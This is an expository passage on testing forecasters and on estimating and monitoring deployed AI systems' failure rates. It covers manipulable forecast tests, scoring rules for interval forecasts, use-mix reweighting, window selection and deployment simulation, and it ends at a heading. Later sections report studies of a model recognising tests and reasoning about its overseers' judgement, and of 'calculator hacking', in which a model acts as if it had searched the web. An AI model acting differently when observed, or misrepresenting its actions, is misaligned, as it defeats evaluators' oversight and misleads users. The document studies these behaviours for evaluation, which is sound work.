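Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem extends beyond calibration. If a test has a deadline, and a forecaster who announces the true chances passes it with probability at least 95% whatever those chances are, then some random strategy also passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same kind of minimax argument as Hart's for calibration, in which announcing the true chances is the forecaster's good reply to each strategy of nature.

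A forecaster who knows nothing can use a simple strategy to pass the likelihood test in *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) with high probability. The evaluator chooses a benchmark model and passes anyone who gave the observed record a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten yes-or-no trials have 1,024 possible records. The forecaster picks one at random, gives it probability zero, and raises the benchmark's probabilities for all the others in proportion. Whichever record occurs, the forecaster passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

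A stricter pass mark, such as requiring a forecaster's probability for the record to be 20 times the benchmark's, would stop this trick, because the ignorant forecaster's probability is never more than slightly above the benchmark's. But an expert would then fail whenever the benchmark was right, which violates the condition that the test must pass the truth.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the theorem to tests with no deadline for rejecting a forecaster, provided they use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Shmaya extended it to every Borel test, a class that includes practically any rule one could write down. If a forecaster knows such a test in advance, an evaluator who has only that one forecaster's announcements therefore cannot use the test to prove the forecaster's knowledge, however long the record.

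### Ways around the theorems

One solution is to ask for more than daily forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, but the forecaster must submit a complete theory, with a forecast for every possible history. For 30 days of rain or no rain, this means more than a billion forecasts. A computer program with fixed code is such a theory, however, because the evaluator can run it on histories that never occurred. The test is not guaranteed to reach a verdict by any fixed date. Pomatto notes that a test with such a guarantee can be manipulated even when forecasters submit complete theories, unless the evaluator restricts which theories are allowed.

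Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of success is the same on every trial and is a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. A forecaster has to name it. The evaluator compares the forecaster with a hypothetical Bayesian who starts by giving all 99 values equal probability. The forecaster passes if the observed record is more probable under the named value than under the Bayesian's mixture of all 99. After enough trials, this test almost always passes the right value and fails any wrong one, so someone who picks a value at random passes about once in 99 attempts.

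Pomatto proves that this works in general if some mixture of the permitted theories is sufficiently different from each of them, and that a test of this type is then the best available. The drawback is that the evaluator must rule out some theories in advance. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test for forecasters whose theories treat the order of trials as irrelevant, but such theories imply that the frequency settles, so an evaluator who doubts that it does cannot rely on the test. Olszewski and Sandroni add that if the process is known to be as simple as repeated tosses of one coin, the evaluator could learn the chance from the data without any forecaster.

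Limits on computation can also prevent an ignorant forecaster from passing a test. The minimax proof shows that a cheating strategy exists, but finding it can be infeasible. Some tests run quickly, yet an ignorant forecaster can pass them only by solving computationally hard problems. An evaluator can design a test with this property, but ordinary calibration tests lack it and are easy to cheat.

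The most practical solution is to compare forecasters. Suppose one of two forecasters, the expert, announces the true chances. Divide the probability the other forecaster gave to the observed outcomes by the probability the expert gave them. This ratio is the capital of a bettor in a fair game, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *On comparison of expert* (2017) derives an essentially unique test for comparing two experts, based on this kind of ratio. The expert has this advantage only because we assume that one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither is, the comparison still produces a winner, who may know very little.

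### Brier scores from different months

Comparisons can also be misleading when forecasters face different base rates. A forecaster who knows only the overall failure rate $r$ and always announces it has an expected Brier score of $r(1-r)$. This is 0.25 in a month when half of all trials fail, and 0.0099 in a month when 1% do. Even in the earlier twelve-month record, where the rate ranged from 0.80% to 1.50%, the score would range from 0.0079 to 0.0148.

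Suppose the forecaster now gains some skill by correctly using a warning sign that appears before 80% of failures and 20% of successes.

| | 1% month | 50% month |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with the warning sign | 3.9% | 80% |
| Forecast without it | 0.25% | 20% |
| Average Brier score | 0.0097 | 0.16 |
| Score from announcing the base rate | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Improvement | 2% | 36% |

The warning sign is equally reliable in both months, but the skilled forecaster's score in the 50% month is 16 times as high as an unskilled forecaster's in the 1% month. Dividing by the base-rate score, a common correction, does not solve the problem, because the same ability then counts as a 2% improvement in one month and a 36% improvement in the other.

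Pooling the months distorts the scores in a different way. With equal numbers of trials in each month, the pooled failure rate is 25.5%, and a forecaster who always announces that rate scores 0.19. A forecaster who announces 1% in one month and 50% in the other scores 0.13, which is 32% better, without being able to tell apart any two trials in the same month. The improvement reflects real skill if the forecaster saw the change coming, but not if everyone knew the monthly rates in advance.

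### Comparing forecasters on the same trials

The remedy is to score both forecasters on the same trials and average the differences between their scores. Suppose forecaster A always predicts a 1% chance of failure and B always predicts 2%. On a trial without a failure, A's Brier score is better by 0.0003. On a trial with a failure, B's is better by 0.0197. They tie when 1.5% of trials fail, as in month 5 of the twelve-month record, and A wins in the other months. Both forecasters face the same failure rate, so neither gains an advantage from an easy month. But which one scores better can still depend on that rate, and a few failures can decide the result.

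The evaluator may want to check the comparison every week and stop once the result is clear. Conventional tests, such as the one Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, assume that the score differences come from a stable process and that the sample size is fixed in advance. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas dropped both assumptions in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, first released in 2021. They estimate one forecaster's average advantage over the other so far, which may keep changing forever.

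Let $d_i$ be B's score minus A's on trial $i$, so that a positive value favours A, and let $\delta_i$ be its expected value given everything that happened before the trial. For scores between 0 and 1 and any fixed $\lambda > 0$, a simple bound of this kind holds with probability at least 95%, for all $n$ at once:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i \le \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

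The result follows from a betting test in which the capital after $n$ trials is $e^{\lambda\sum(d_i-\delta_i)-\lambda^2 n/2}$. By an inequality of Hoeffding's, this capital cannot grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies. The argument holds even if the $\delta_i$ differ and their average does not converge.

This simple bound is too loose for rare failures. With $\lambda = 0.025$ and 10,000 trials, the margin is 0.024, more than twice the entire Brier score in a month with a 1% failure rate. If the true failure rate is 1%, A's expected advantage over B is only 0.0001 per trial, but the score differences vary so little that the typical chance error in their average after 10,000 trials is about 0.00002. An evaluator of a reliable system therefore needs one of Choe and Ramdas's bounds that adapt to the observed variance.

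Forecasters sometimes answer different sets of questions. Suppose A scores 0.05 on an easy question and 0.15 on a harder one, while B scores 0.12 on the same harder question and 0.22 on one harder still. A has the better average, 0.10 against 0.17, but B did better on the only question they both answered. A statistical adjustment generalises this reasoning by treating each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise, and estimating the effects together.

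ForecastBench, a live benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, uses an adjustment of this type. AI models and people forecast events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, the institute reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best AI model in its data, GPT-4.5. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, so superforecasters may no longer be ahead.

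The adjustment assumes that a given difference in ability changes the score by the same amount on every question. This can be far from true, because the warning sign improves the Brier score by 0.09 in the 50% month but by only 0.0002 in the 1% month. Two forecasters who answered questions with very different base rates are therefore hard to compare even after adjustment.

### Why interval forecasts resist scoring

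A forecaster who expects the failure rate to change may prefer to announce an interval, such as 1% to 2%. A useful score must check whether the frequency on the trials with that forecast falls inside the interval. It must also reward narrow intervals, because the interval from 0% to 100% contains every possible frequency, but it must not push forecasters to claim more precision than they have.

For precise forecasts, the Brier score encourages honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is $p$ and announces $r$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$, which is lowest when $r = p$. A score is strictly proper if announcing one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011) that no continuous single-number score is strictly proper for interval forecasts.

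The reason is easiest to see with a score that is never negative and equals the Brier score for precise forecasts. Suppose an interval forecast scores $a$ if the event occurs and $b$ if it does not.

- If $\sqrt a + \sqrt b \ge 1$, some precise forecast costs no more than the interval in either case. A forecaster whose honest opinion is the interval loses nothing by announcing the precise forecast.
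- If $\sqrt a + \sqrt b < 1$, some precise forecast costs more than the interval in both cases. A forecaster whose honest opinion is that precise forecast does better by announcing the interval.

Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate both failures. One natural score uses the more favourable end of the interval, which is the upper end if the event occurs and the lower end if it does not. The interval from 0% to 100% therefore always gets a perfect score of zero. Adding the interval's width as a penalty gives the interval from 25% to 75% a score of 9/16 whether or not the event occurs, which is worse than the 1/4 for a forecast of exactly 50%.

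Their own repair uses two scores, one for each end of the interval. Each score gives a cautious forecaster, who judges each announcement by its worst expected score, an incentive to report the corresponding end honestly. Adding the scores would destroy this incentive, so the evaluator compares forecasts by the score for one end and uses the other score only to break ties. This can elicit an honest interval, but it ranks forecasters poorly because exact ties are rare, so one end of the interval would almost never count.

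### Scoring the bets an interval implies

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, treats an interval as a policy for accepting bets. The interval's score is a weighted total of two kinds of error: accepting bets that lose and rejecting bets that would have won.

A simplified version shows how the weights matter. Suppose tickets that pay €1 if an event occurs are on offer at every price from €0 to €1. A forecaster with an interval from 30% to 70% buys tickets that cost less than 30 cents, sells tickets at prices above 70 cents, and does nothing in between. Averaged over all prices, the errors are the same whether or not the event occurs:

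| Forecast | Losses on accepted bets | Gains missed | Total, equal weights | Total, losses weighted fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When losses and missed gains count equally, the precise forecast scores best. If losses count five times as much, the interval from 30% to 70% beats both the precise forecast and the uninformative interval from 0% to 100%. It does so even for a forecaster who is sure that the chance is exactly 50%, so the score measures how well the forecast suits an evaluator with a particular attitude to losses, not what the forecaster believes.

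Konek wants to show that a set of acceptable bets is coherent exactly when it is undominated under some score of this kind, meaning that no rival does better in every possible outcome. So far, the results cover only a limited class of sets. A condition that would have helped to guarantee coherence turned out to leave few scores to choose from.

### Scoring the decision an interval leads to

An evaluator who knows what a forecast is for can score it by the decision it leads to. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) consider a user who takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the forecast set, and they score the forecast by the loss that this action incurs. To summarise many trials, they take the largest average loss over the set of probabilities that describes the data.

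In the umbrella example, suppose the chance of rain is 10% in some stretches and 40% in others. For a forecast of 10% to 40%, the worst expected loss is 0.9 with an umbrella and 1.2 without, so the user carries one. The forecast's score is 0.9, the expected loss in the stretches when rain is least likely. No other constant forecast can score better, and Fröhlich and Williamson prove that reporting the true set always scores at least as well as any other constant report.

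However, a constant forecast of 30% leads to the same action and gets the same score. It implies a cost of only 0.7 a day, while the interval correctly implies a worst-case cost of 0.9. An insurer who charged the user 0.7 to cover the cost would lose 0.2 a day during the drier stretches. For interval forecasts, a good score and a trustworthy estimate of cost are therefore separate goals, and Fröhlich and Williamson call the second calibration.

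They prove that a forecast set that contains the true one never understates the worst-case loss, while a set too narrow to contain it understates that loss for some decision. The interval from 0 to 1 never understates the loss either, but it can overstate it. It gives a worst-case loss of 1 a day for carrying the umbrella, when the true figure is 0.9.

Their experiments show the same trade-off. In one, they predicted whether people in the 50 US states had jobs, and scored each model on the state where it did worst. A forecast set that combined a separate model for each state had the worst test score of the seven methods on three of four decision problems. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have rejected it, even though its loss estimates were the most trustworthy. It almost never understated its losses, whereas the other methods sometimes did so by a wide margin.

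This approach works only when the decision is known. For a single decision, a precise forecast often does as well as a set, as the 30% forecast does here. The case for the true set is stronger when different users will face different decisions, because every rival constant forecast does strictly worse than the true set on some decision.

### Rewarding honest intervals at random

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster with a set of probabilities often cannot tell which of two reports has the better expected score, because the answer depends on which member of the set is used. In their solution, the user announces in advance only a random procedure for choosing among the members.

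Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is between 30% and 70%. The user draws a random point between the two ends of the forecaster's report, treats it as a precise forecast, and computes its Brier score. To find the expected score for each possible draw, the forecaster takes the event's chance to be the corresponding point between 30% and 70%. If the report is honest, the two points always coincide, and the expected score is as low as possible for every draw. If the forecaster reports exactly 50%, they coincide only when the corresponding point is also 50%, and the expected score is about 0.013 higher on average. Reporting 0% to 100% also raises the expected score on average, so the method penalizes both false precision and excessive caution.

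Singh and colleagues prove that such a random score is strictly proper if every weighting of the set's extreme members is possible and each precise probability has its own best action. The Brier score meets the second requirement because each chance has a different best report. The umbrella decision does not, because every chance of rain above 25% has the same best action. A score based only on the cost of that decision therefore could not distinguish an interval of 30% to 40% from one of 50% to 60%.

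The method also requires forecasters to use the user's random weighting to resolve their own uncertainty when they judge their prospects. A forecaster who instead prepares for the worst case can still gain by reporting 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.25 whatever the chance is. Reporting the honest interval would give an expected score of about 0.30 if the chance were always at the unfavourable end for the point drawn.

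## Estimating an AI system's failure rate when its use shifts

An AI system whose work keeps changing has several failure rates at once, and an evaluator has to choose one before choosing a method.

| Rate | A question it answers |
|---|---|
| Over the whole log | How many refunds does the company owe for last year? |
| Over a recent window | How often is the system failing now? |
| On a fixed reference mix of requests | Is the new model better than the old one? |
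| In the worst recent period | How many failures must the support team be able to handle in a month? |
| On future use | Should the company offer the system to hospitals next year? |

In the twelve-month record, the failure rate is 1.14% over the whole log, 1.27% over the last three months and 1.50% in the worst month. All three figures are correct for the logged requests, but they predict later failures only if later requests are similar.

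The worst month's failure rate also needs a correction for chance. Even if the underlying rate were constant at 1.14%, the highest of twelve monthly rates would average about 1.31% with 10,000 interactions a month.

A reference mix is a fixed set of requests on which the evaluator runs every new model. Changes in use then can't affect the comparison, but the set gradually stops resembling what users ask for. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) computes a rate of this kind by averaging the failure rates on 90 prompts, with 9,000 generated responses per model. It then multiplies that rate by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a million queries, a model with a 0.1% failure rate will fail about 1,000 times and one with a 1% rate about 10,000 times, although both could easily pass a test of 100 prompts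 without a failure. The estimate is accurate only if real traffic fails as often as those 90 prompts, each counted equally. The comparison between models also changes with the definition of failure, for example when it includes gibberish as well as unsafe answers.

### How the use mix changes the total

The use mix is the share of traffic that falls to each kind of task, user or setting. If type $k$ has share $w_k$ and success rate $r_k$, the overall success rate is

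$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded without help on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Both estimates cover 1 August to 18 October 2026.

If a team gives its agents only these two kinds of task, in equal numbers, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 68% with no change in the model. The overall rate can also fall while the agents improve. If success rises to 85% on monitoring and 35% on serving code, but monitoring drops from 80% of the tasks to 30%, the overall rate falls from 68% to 50%. This could happen when a team starts to trust its agents with harder work.

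OpenAI also reported that, from March to October, the rate at which agents succeeded without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI calculated these rates with a revised method and warned that its researchers may be delegating different tasks than before. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) attributes the rise to some combination of stronger models and better choices about what to delegate.

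Grouping tasks by length removes one possible explanation, a shift from long tasks to short ones. It doesn't remove a shift toward easier tasks of the same length. The following invented figures would produce the reported totals for two-to-four-hour tasks:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tasks, share of all tasks | 20% | 39% |
| Success on monitoring | 55% | 79% |
| Success on serving code | 15% | 25% |
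| Overall success | 23% | 46% |

With March's mix and October's success rates, the overall success rate would have been 36%. Better agents would then account for 13 points of the 23-point rise, and the changed mix for the other 10. With October's mix in both months, better agents would account for 15 points. To make this calculation with real figures, an evaluator needs each task type's share and success rate in both months.

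The reported success rate also depends on how the developer counts tasks. The Rundown AI found that the success charts in OpenAI's September report excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A drop in the number of uncertain outcomes could therefore change the reported rate even if agents performed as before. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for those tasks by more than half.

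Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The figure weights tasks by human working time, so an eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks. It isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the two figures count different events, cover different mixes of tasks and use different weights.

### How far back to look

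An evaluator estimating the current failure rate has to decide how much of the log to average. A short window contains few failures, so chance has a large effect on the estimate, while a long window includes data from when the rate was different.

Suppose the current failure rate is $r$ and has been changing steadily by $b$ per interaction. The average over the last $n$ interactions has two sources of error:

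1. Chance contributes a variance of $v/n$, where $v = r(1-r)$.
2. The data in the window are on average $n/2$ interactions old, so the average differs from the current rate by about $bn/2$.

The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this difference:

$$\frac{v}{n} + \frac{b^2n^2}{4}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives $v/n^2 = b^2n/2$, so the best window is

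$$n^* = \left(\frac{2v}{b^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

At a rate near 1.14%, $v$ is about 0.0113. If the rate moves by half a percentage point per 30,000 interactions, $b$ is about $1.67\times10^{-7}$, and the best window is about 9,300 interactions.

| Interactions averaged | Error from chance | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.34 points | 0.01 points | 0.34 points |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
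| 9,300 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 15,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 30,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 60,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Extending the window beyond the last 9,300 interactions makes the estimate worse. The last 1,000 interactions give a better estimate than the last 60,000, even though the longer window has far less error from chance. The evaluator doesn't need to know the drift accurately, since any window from 5,000 to 15,000 interactions is nearly as good as the best one.

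If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the combined error is half as large. Checking more interactions each month has a similar effect, because the rate then moves less from one checked interaction to the next. At 10,000 checks a month, the best window covers about 28 days. At 100,000 checks a month, the best window contains about 43,000 interactions but covers only 13 days. The error falls by a little more than half.

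Fitting a straight line to the recent data and using its end point as the estimate would remove the error from old data if the drift were perfectly steady, but it doubles the error from chance. Over 30,000 interactions, the line would have an error of about 0.12 points, slightly less than that of the best average. But a line is inaccurate when the drift reverses. A line fitted to months 3 to 5 of the twelve-month record would have predicted a failure rate of about 2.1% for month 7, when the actual rate was 0.95%.

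### Windows chosen from the data

The formula for the best window requires the speed of the drift, which evaluators seldom know. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose a window without estimating it:

1. Start with the most recent observation.
2. Compare the estimate from the last $r$ observations with the estimate from the last $2r$.
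3. If the difference is small enough for chance to explain, double the window and repeat.
4. If the difference is larger, the rate has probably changed within the longer window, so stop and use the last $r$.

They proved that, with high probability, the resulting error is at most a constant multiple of the best bound available to someone who knew the drift in advance. Earlier methods with such a guarantee had to be given a limit on the drift at the start.

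The constants in the proof are too large for evaluating rare failures. Suppose a failure rate jumps from 1% to 2%, and 10,000 interactions have followed. The observed rate is 2% over the last 10,000 interactions and 1.5% over the last 20,000, a difference of half a percentage point. With constants that cover every possible rate at 95% confidence, the method would stop only at a difference of about 17 points. A half-point difference would be enough only after more than ten million interactions had followed the jump.

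Calculating the sampling error from the data improves on assuming the worst case, since the observed rate of rare failures varies much less than the worst case allows. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) does this when estimating the share of each category in a list, so its method could help track a changing mix of uses.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, apply a similar idea to estimating a model's current error. For each possible window of recent data, they calculate an allowance for chance from the observed variance and compare the window's average with that of every shorter window. Any difference too large for the two windows' chance allowances to explain becomes an allowance for old data. They choose the window whose allowances for chance and old data have the smallest sum. When the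 process drifts steadily and each period has one observation, the method's error shrinks with the drift at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose a system fails on exactly 1% of 10,000 interactions in each of eleven months and on 2% in the twelfth. With the settings Han and colleagues used in their experiments, the calculation gives:

| Months averaged | Estimated rate | Allowance for chance | Allowance for old data | Total |
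|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 0.34 points | 0 points | 0.34 points |
| 2 | 1.50% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.33% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 1.08% | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The method averages two months and gives a failure rate of 1.5%, which is better than the yearly average of 1.08% but still half a percentage point too low. With the more cautious settings that the theorem requires for 95% confidence, it averages nine months and gives 1.1%. An evaluator who worries more about missing a rise in the rate than about a noisy estimate should therefore also look at the latest month alone.

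Han and colleagues tested their windows on the related task of choosing among prediction models. For the share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks, a fixed window of 64 weeks worked best. The adaptive method's error was about 40% higher, but far below that of a one-week window. For apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly over 192 months, a fixed window of four months worked best, with an average squared error of 0.069, compared with 0.071 for the adaptive method and 0.095 for a fixed window covering the whole record. The adaptive method performed reasonably on both records without anyone having to know which kind of record it was.

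These methods discard old data even when it could help. Han and colleagues point out that their method does not check for seasonal patterns or trends. When failures are seasonal, data from last May could predict this May's failure rate better than data from April.

### Reweighting by task type

Old data also remains useful when the mix of tasks changes but the failure rate for each type of task stays the same. The evaluator can then estimate the overall failure rate by taking each type's rate from a long log and weighting it by that type's share of recent traffic. Statisticians call this post-stratification.

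| Type of task | Share of the log | Failure rate | Share of current traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 3% | 50% |
| Questions | 30% | 1% | 20% |
| Writing | 50% | 0.5% | 30% |

The overall failure rate in the log is 1.15%, but the current mix of requests implies a rate of 1.85%. If each request is labeled by type, the evaluator can calculate this new rate as soon as the mix changes, before many of the new failures have occurred. With 10,000 logged interactions, the new estimate has a typical error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for the plain average, because half of the estimate's weight now comes from only 2,000 coding requests.

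Reweighting can't account for a new kind of task, because the evaluator has no measured failure rate for it. If new tasks make up 10% of traffic and the other types keep their relative shares, the known types contribute 1.67 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which could be anywhere from 1.67% to 11.67%. To narrow this range, the evaluator has to test the system on the new tasks or assume something about them. For instance, assuming that the system fails on at most 10% of them would lower the upper end to 2.67%.

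The failure rate within a type can also change. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible causes, including new user populations, changes to the sources or tools a model uses, and updates to the model itself. If coding requests in the example become harder and fail 4% of the time instead of 3%, the true overall rate is 2.35%, but the reweighted estimate stays at 1.85%. Splitting coding into easier and harder requests would help if the labels captured the difference. A model update is harder to handle because it can change every type's rate at once and make the whole log out of date.

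Splitting the log into more types leaves fewer failures in each. Suppose a type has 200 logged interactions and no failures. Its estimated failure rate is zero, but a true rate of 1.5% would still produce no failures in 200 interactions about 5% of the time. If that type grows to half of all traffic, it could add 0.75 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even though the log contains no failures of that type.

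The rarest failures may not appear in any type of conversation sampled. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. If a filter could find the riskiest 0.1% of traffic, and 90% of these failures occurred there, a million conversations from that traffic would contain about 90 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 0.001 would give those failures' contribution to the overall rate. The remaining 10% of failures would still be nearly impossible to measure, and an evaluator who has never seen this kind of failure can't know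 how many the filter misses.

### Forecasts made before release

Before a new model is released, developers have no log of its behaviour and usually rely on tests in controlled settings. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They concluded in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that controlled tests can't account for the dynamics of real use, and that methods for measuring systems after release are still immature.

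Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well misbehaviour rates estimated before a model's release match the rates after it. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. This amounts to reweighting with each conversation as its own type, so nobody has to decide on categories of use. The method still assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

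The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. The sample includes only ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and it excludes business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of the traffic.

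The simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. On the subset of misbehaviours that those tests cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. Difficult prompts can be useful for finding failures but a poor guide to how often those failures will occur.

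The simulation did less well when compared with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. An evaluator who expects little change can therefore use the last known rate with little loss of accuracy. The simulation is worth running mainly to find the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates will change substantially.

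The simulation missed one large exception, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. For the largest misses, the newer conversations did not remove most of the error, so the age of the old ones was not the main cause. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

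This result is encouraging, but it covers only the modest changes in use between these releases. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy when a model gains new abilities or tools, because old conversations do not contain the new kinds of requests people will then make.

Their results also give some idea of how much a badly outdated use mix reduces accuracy. When they repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of cases, the simulation still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. Outside evaluators without access to private logs can therefore get a rough estimate, at least for chat. WildChat came from people using older versions of ChatGPT, so it may be less informative about other companies' models.

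A forecast can also be wrong because the underlying rate keeps changing. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changing use can't explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, partly to average out seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. The window problem therefore also applies to choosing test conversations.

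### When a model recognises a test

Controlled tests can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. Running more tests would then give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, which is lower than the rate with real users.

Williams and colleagues studied whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They gave separate copies of the model complete records of its work and asked which of the two each record came from. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable from obvious features such as exam-style questions. Simulated deployments were labelled as tests at rates much closer to those for real conversations, since the simulations start from real messages.

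This result shows that the model can identify tests when asked. To check whether it also thinks about them unprompted, the researchers searched its written reasoning. The model wrote that it was undergoing an alignment test (a test of whether it pursues improper goals) in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases from such tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how its overseers would judge it in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

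The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is less direct. An automated check rated both kinds of reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. Williams and colleagues did not measure how much this influence changed the failure rate. Suppose, for example, that a model fails 0.2% of the time when it treats a conversation as a test and 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate is about 0.21% in tests and 0.96% in real use.

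Realistic tests are hardest to build for agents, which may make hundreds of calls to outside tools in one task. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another model has to imitate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judging model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With basic imitation, the judging model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

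### From forecast to first data

As real conversations arrive, the evaluator has to decide how quickly to replace the forecast with the observed failure rate. The forecast's typical error, a factor of 1.75, is about as large as the chance error in a count of three failures, so once the log contains several failures of a given kind, the log is usually more informative than the forecast.

For a failure rate of 1%, this takes a few hundred interactions. For a rate of 2 in 100,000, it takes more than 150,000 interactions, and the forecast remains useful for much longer. The forecast for calculator hacking would have failed quickly, because it implied about 0.2 cases in the first 10,000 conversations, while the actual rate implied three or four.

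## Monitoring a deployed AI system over time

Once a system has been running for a few weeks, the evaluator's task changes from estimating the failure rate to noticing quickly when it rises. This requires checking the log repeatedly, but ordinary statistical methods assume that the evaluator checks it only once.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose a system's failure rate is constant, and an evaluator calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval for it from all the data so far. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate. If the evaluator recalculates the interval after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. After 100 batches it is about 37%, and it keeps rising toward 100%. This happens because the interval always extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, while the running frequency's error, measured in standard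 errors, keeps returning to values near $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which grows without limit. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes this as a trap for anyone who monitors a deployed model.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a routine that it calls the industry default, which applies a 5% test to a rolling window of recent data after every new observation. On streams of about 240 observations in which nothing changed, the routine raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

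### Confidence sequences

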